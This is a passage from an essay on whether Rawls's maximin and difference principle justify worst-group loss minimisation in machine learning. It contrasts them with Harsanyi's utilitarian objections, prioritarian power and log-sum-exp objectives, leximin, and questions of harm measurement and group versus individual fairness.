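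Harsanyi argues against maximin as a decision rule using the example of a New Yorker who can take either a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi concludes that following maximin amounts to giving the worst outcome a probability of one or nearly one.

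The toy problem complicates this claim, because which group is worst off depends on the answer chosen. Someone certain of being in the minority would choose +1, which leaves the majority with a loss of 4. Maximin gives 0, the same answer someone would choose to minimize expected loss if they thought they were equally likely to be in either group. That belief is less extreme than certainty, but it still puts the chance of being in the minority at five times its real value.

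Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and offered reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, also argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not about the technicalities of decision theory. Rawls wanted to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi wanted an impersonal standard that adds up everyone's utility.

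Reciprocity became Rawls's main argument for the difference principle, under which better-off people never gain at the expense of worse-off people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Whether this supports θ = 0 depends on the starting point. Any move from 0, where losses are equal, towards −0.8, where average-loss training leaves the model, helps the majority at the minority's expense, and any move back does the reverse. The argument therefore favours 0 only if equal losses are the right benchmark. Philosophers still debate what reciprocity requires. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses a more personal form of it than Rawls was willing to accept.

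### Tiny gains and large losses

Harsanyi also objects to maximin as a standard of distribution. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months of life. On Harsanyi's reading, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, because it always puts the slightest interest of the worst-off person above the most important interests of everyone else.

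The toy problem is a mild test of this objection, because the minority has a lot to gain. Suppose instead that a developer must choose between two models for the same 90:10 population.

| Model | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Maximin selects Y, which lowers each minority member's loss by 0.01 and raises each majority member's by 0.94. Few people in the minority would feel entitled to ask for Y.

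Rawls conceded that one family of rival views was much harder to argue against than pure utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these views protect basic liberties and opportunities, guarantee everyone an adequate minimum income, and then maximise average utility. If people can live with the guaranteed minimum, it is no longer rational to consider only the worst outcome. Diana and colleagues' cap on every group's error works similarly. In the toy problem, a cap of 2.25 gives −0.5.

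Rawls objected to guaranteeing only a minimum, arguing that people who receive it but see others pull ahead may lose self-respect and withdraw from public life. That worry is serious for a whole economy, but it is a weaker reason to reduce an autocomplete system's worst-group error from a tolerable rate to the lowest possible one.

### Extra weight without absolute priority

Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) places this view between utilitarianism and maximin, citing the philosopher Derek Parfit. A prioritarian developer could raise each loss to a power greater than 1 before averaging. Squaring the losses, for example, makes a small reduction in a loss of 2 count twice as much as the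 same reduction in a loss of 1.

In the toy problem, the average of the squared losses is

0.9(θ + 1)⁴ + 0.1(θ − 1)⁴.

It is lowest where 9(1 + θ)³ = (1 − θ)³. Taking cube roots gives 2.08(1 + θ) = 1 − θ, so θ is about −0.35. The table shows how higher powers move the answer towards maximin.

| Power | Best θ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average loss) | −0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
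| 2 | −0.35 | 0.42 | 1.82 | 0.56 |
| 3 | −0.22 | 0.61 | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| 10 | −0.06 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Squaring the losses gives the minority almost two thirds of the benefit it gets from maximin, and raises the average loss by less than a third as much. It also avoids Harsanyi's objection in the earlier example, because X has a much lower average squared loss than Y. Y would be chosen only if the losses were raised to a power above 125.

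Rigobon proposes a different range of objectives between the same two ends:

(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × loss)).

When λ is close to zero, this is nearly the average loss, and when λ is large, it is nearly the highest loss. In the toy problem, λ = 1 gives −0.36, almost the same answer as squaring. A developer can plot the average and worst losses for many values of λ and choose a point on the curve. In Rigobon's tests on real data, more complex models could lower both losses at the same time, as the toy model could when its inputs revealed the group.

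Prioritarianism doesn't determine the power or the value of λ, and each version's answer also depends on how the developer expresses the loss. Adding 1 to everyone's loss changes neither the average-loss answer nor the maximin answer, but it moves the answer from squared losses from −0.35 to −0.53. An irreducible loss that everyone shares can therefore reduce the priority given to the worse-off. The addition doesn't change the answer from Rigobon's objective, but doubling every loss does. Doubling has no effect on the answers from versions that raise losses to a power.

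### When the worst-off tie

Maximin gives no weight to gains for anyone above the minimum, even when those gains harm no one. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) compares two search systems, each with three users. One scores 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for them, and the other scores 1, 0.8 and 0.1, where higher is better. Maximin ranks the systems equally because both have a minimum of 0.1. Leximin compares the worst-off people first, then the second-worst-off if the worst-off tie, and so on, so it ranks the system with 0.9 higher. Harsanyi notes that Rawls also favoured leximin where a more specific principle was necessary.

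Ties are common in search because most systems fail completely on at least one request. In one task from a 2021 evaluation, 83% of the entries tied on their worst result. Leximin can separate tied entries, and its ranking can differ greatly from the ranking by average score. One system in Diaz's comparisons fell from sixth place to 36th, and another rose from 31st to ninth.

An example in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) shows how much a tie can matter. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four units, everyone dies. If outcomes are judged by survival, maximin ranks this equal to saving eight people, because the worst-off person dies either way, while leximin ranks saving the eight higher.

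But leximin keeps the absolute priority that Harsanyi criticised, so it also selects Y over X. Exact ties are rare when researchers estimate group losses from samples, so a difference of 0.001 in the worst group's measured loss could decide between two models, whatever the other groups' losses.

### Does the difference principle apply to a model?

Rawls developed his principles for the "basic structure" of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, which shape people's life prospects from birth. He warns that the principles may not work for private associations or smaller groups. The difference principle in particular guides laws about the distribution of income, wealth and positions of power, a much larger matter than the accuracy of one speech recogniser.

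In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) calls it an open question whether principles for the basic structure of society can justify fairness measures for models. Rawls described an ideal society in which everyone complies with just institutions, whereas developers often work with records of past discrimination. A rearrest prediction can also affect someone's liberty, which takes priority over the difference principle in Rawls's theory.

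Rawls's answer to the doctor example makes his principle even harder to apply to prediction models. He wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for deciding how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat students. Harsanyi replied that the example works just as well at a larger scale, since a whole country has to decide whether scarce medical resources should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest. He saw no reason why moral principles should change with the number of people involved. If Rawls is right about scale, the difference principle does not cover one hospital's prediction model. If scale makes no difference, as Harsanyi argued, the principle could cover the model, but the doctor example would count against it.

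The difference principle also protects a social position, not whichever group has the highest loss. Rawls defined the least advantaged as the lowest income class, for example unskilled workers. In the census experiment described earlier, the worst-served group was men, and in the celebrity photographs it was blond men. Under the principle, a poor group might have a special claim that a wealthy group with a somewhat higher loss lacks.

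Rawls later limited the difference principle further, to people who take a full part in economic life and whose needs and abilities are within the normal range. He left care for serious disabilities to other principles. This weakens Harsanyi's counterexample of a terminally ill patient. But a developer also cannot justify improving a product for people with serious disabilities, who may be among those it serves worst, simply by citing the difference principle.

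### The same error can do different harm

Even when a group is well chosen, its loss may be a poor measure of its welfare. A misheard word can be much worse for someone who cannot type and depends on voice control than for someone dictating a message for fun. In the tweet experiment, users seemed to place extra value on slang words, which the training loss did not account for.

The table shows how the best answer to the toy problem depends on the relation between error and harm.

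| Harm to each person | θ with lowest average harm | θ with lowest worst-group harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the right answer | −1 | 0 |
| Squared distance | −0.8 | 0 |
| Squared distance, tripled for the minority | −0.5 | +0.27 |

If harm grows in proportion to distance, a utilitarian should choose −1. Choosing −0.8 is then already prioritarian, because squared loss gives extra weight to large distances. The same training run can be consistent with either utilitarianism or prioritarianism, depending on how errors affect people.

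Maximin needs less information here, because any measure of harm that grows with distance in the same way for both groups gives θ = 0. Harsanyi rejects maximin as a moral principle but considers it a useful approximation for problems such as setting income tax, partly because it depends less on detailed comparisons of people's utility. But maximin still requires knowing who is worse off. If each unit of loss does three times as much harm to the minority, equalising the losses at θ = 0 leaves the minority worse off, and maximin gives θ = +0.27 instead.

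Harsanyi thinks people can compare how much different people gain or lose, though often inaccurately. They do so whenever they decide which friend most needs their time. He recommends imagining oneself in the other person's circumstances, with that person's preferences. Developers can also ask users how much different errors harm them, which is more reliable than assuming that the training loss already measures that harm.

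### Individuals inside a group

Rigobon points out that worst-group training is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them. Suppose everyone in group A has a loss of 0.5, while in group B nine people have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 3. Group B's average loss is 0.39, so training gives priority to group A, although the worst-off person is in group B.

Rigobon prefers to apply maximin to individuals rather than groups. This needs no group labels, and group averages cannot hide people with a badly served combination of traits. It is also closer to Rawls's original position, where people behind a veil of ignorance know almost nothing about themselves. Applying maximin to groups assumes a thinner veil, where people know what each group is like and are unsure only which one they belong to. But applying it to individuals means that a single unusual or mislabelled person can determine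 which model is chosen.

Minimizing the highest individual loss also works badly when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose some patients with identical records die and others survive. If the predicted risk of death is d, the squared loss is (1 − d)² for those who die and d² for those who survive. The larger of these losses is smallest at d = 50%, whether the true death rate is 1% or 40%, so doctors learn nothing from the prediction. Averaging losses over a group removes much of this effect of chance. This is a good practical reason to compare groups rather than individuals, though it does not make one person's high loss less harmful.

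Hertweck and colleagues observe that Rawls also illustrated the difference principle with the average expectations of social classes, although most later theories of justice concern individuals. They see group measures as a way to detect structural injustice. No real system gives every individual what an ideal theory requires, and group measures can show whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups. On this view, a high group loss is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself mean that developers should minimise the highest loss whatever the consequences.

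### Using maximin outside Rawls's theory

Those who apply maximin to models can accept many of these limits. Rawls expected that a theory for the basic structure, suitably modified, would help with other problems of justice, and he admitted that the boundary of that structure was vague. A credit-scoring model that most lenders use can affect where people live and whether they can start a business, so it is closer to the basic structure than a photo-labelling product is. Rigobon acknowledges greatly simplifying Rawls's theory, partly by assuming that basic liberties and fair opportunities are already in place.

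Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues that developers need a moral theory to choose among the trade-offs that mathematics can identify. Buijsman draws on Rawls to focus on the most vulnerable groups and the kind of error that affects them most. For example, equalising loan approval rates can lead lenders to offer members of a poorer group more loans they cannot repay, and preventing those mistaken approvals may matter more than equal rates. Unlike minimising the highest recorded loss, this approach takes social position and real harm into account, but it also requires developers to know who is vulnerable and what happens after a decision.

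Diaz argues for worst-case evaluation partly from the purpose of a service. Librarians' codes of ethics often include equal access to information, so a search system with that aim should be judged by its worst-served users as well as its average. A company that mainly wants to maximise engagement may have more reason to use the average. By the same reasoning, a public emergency line has strong reason to put its worst-served callers first. For a film recommender, capping group losses or giving high ones some extra weight may be enough.
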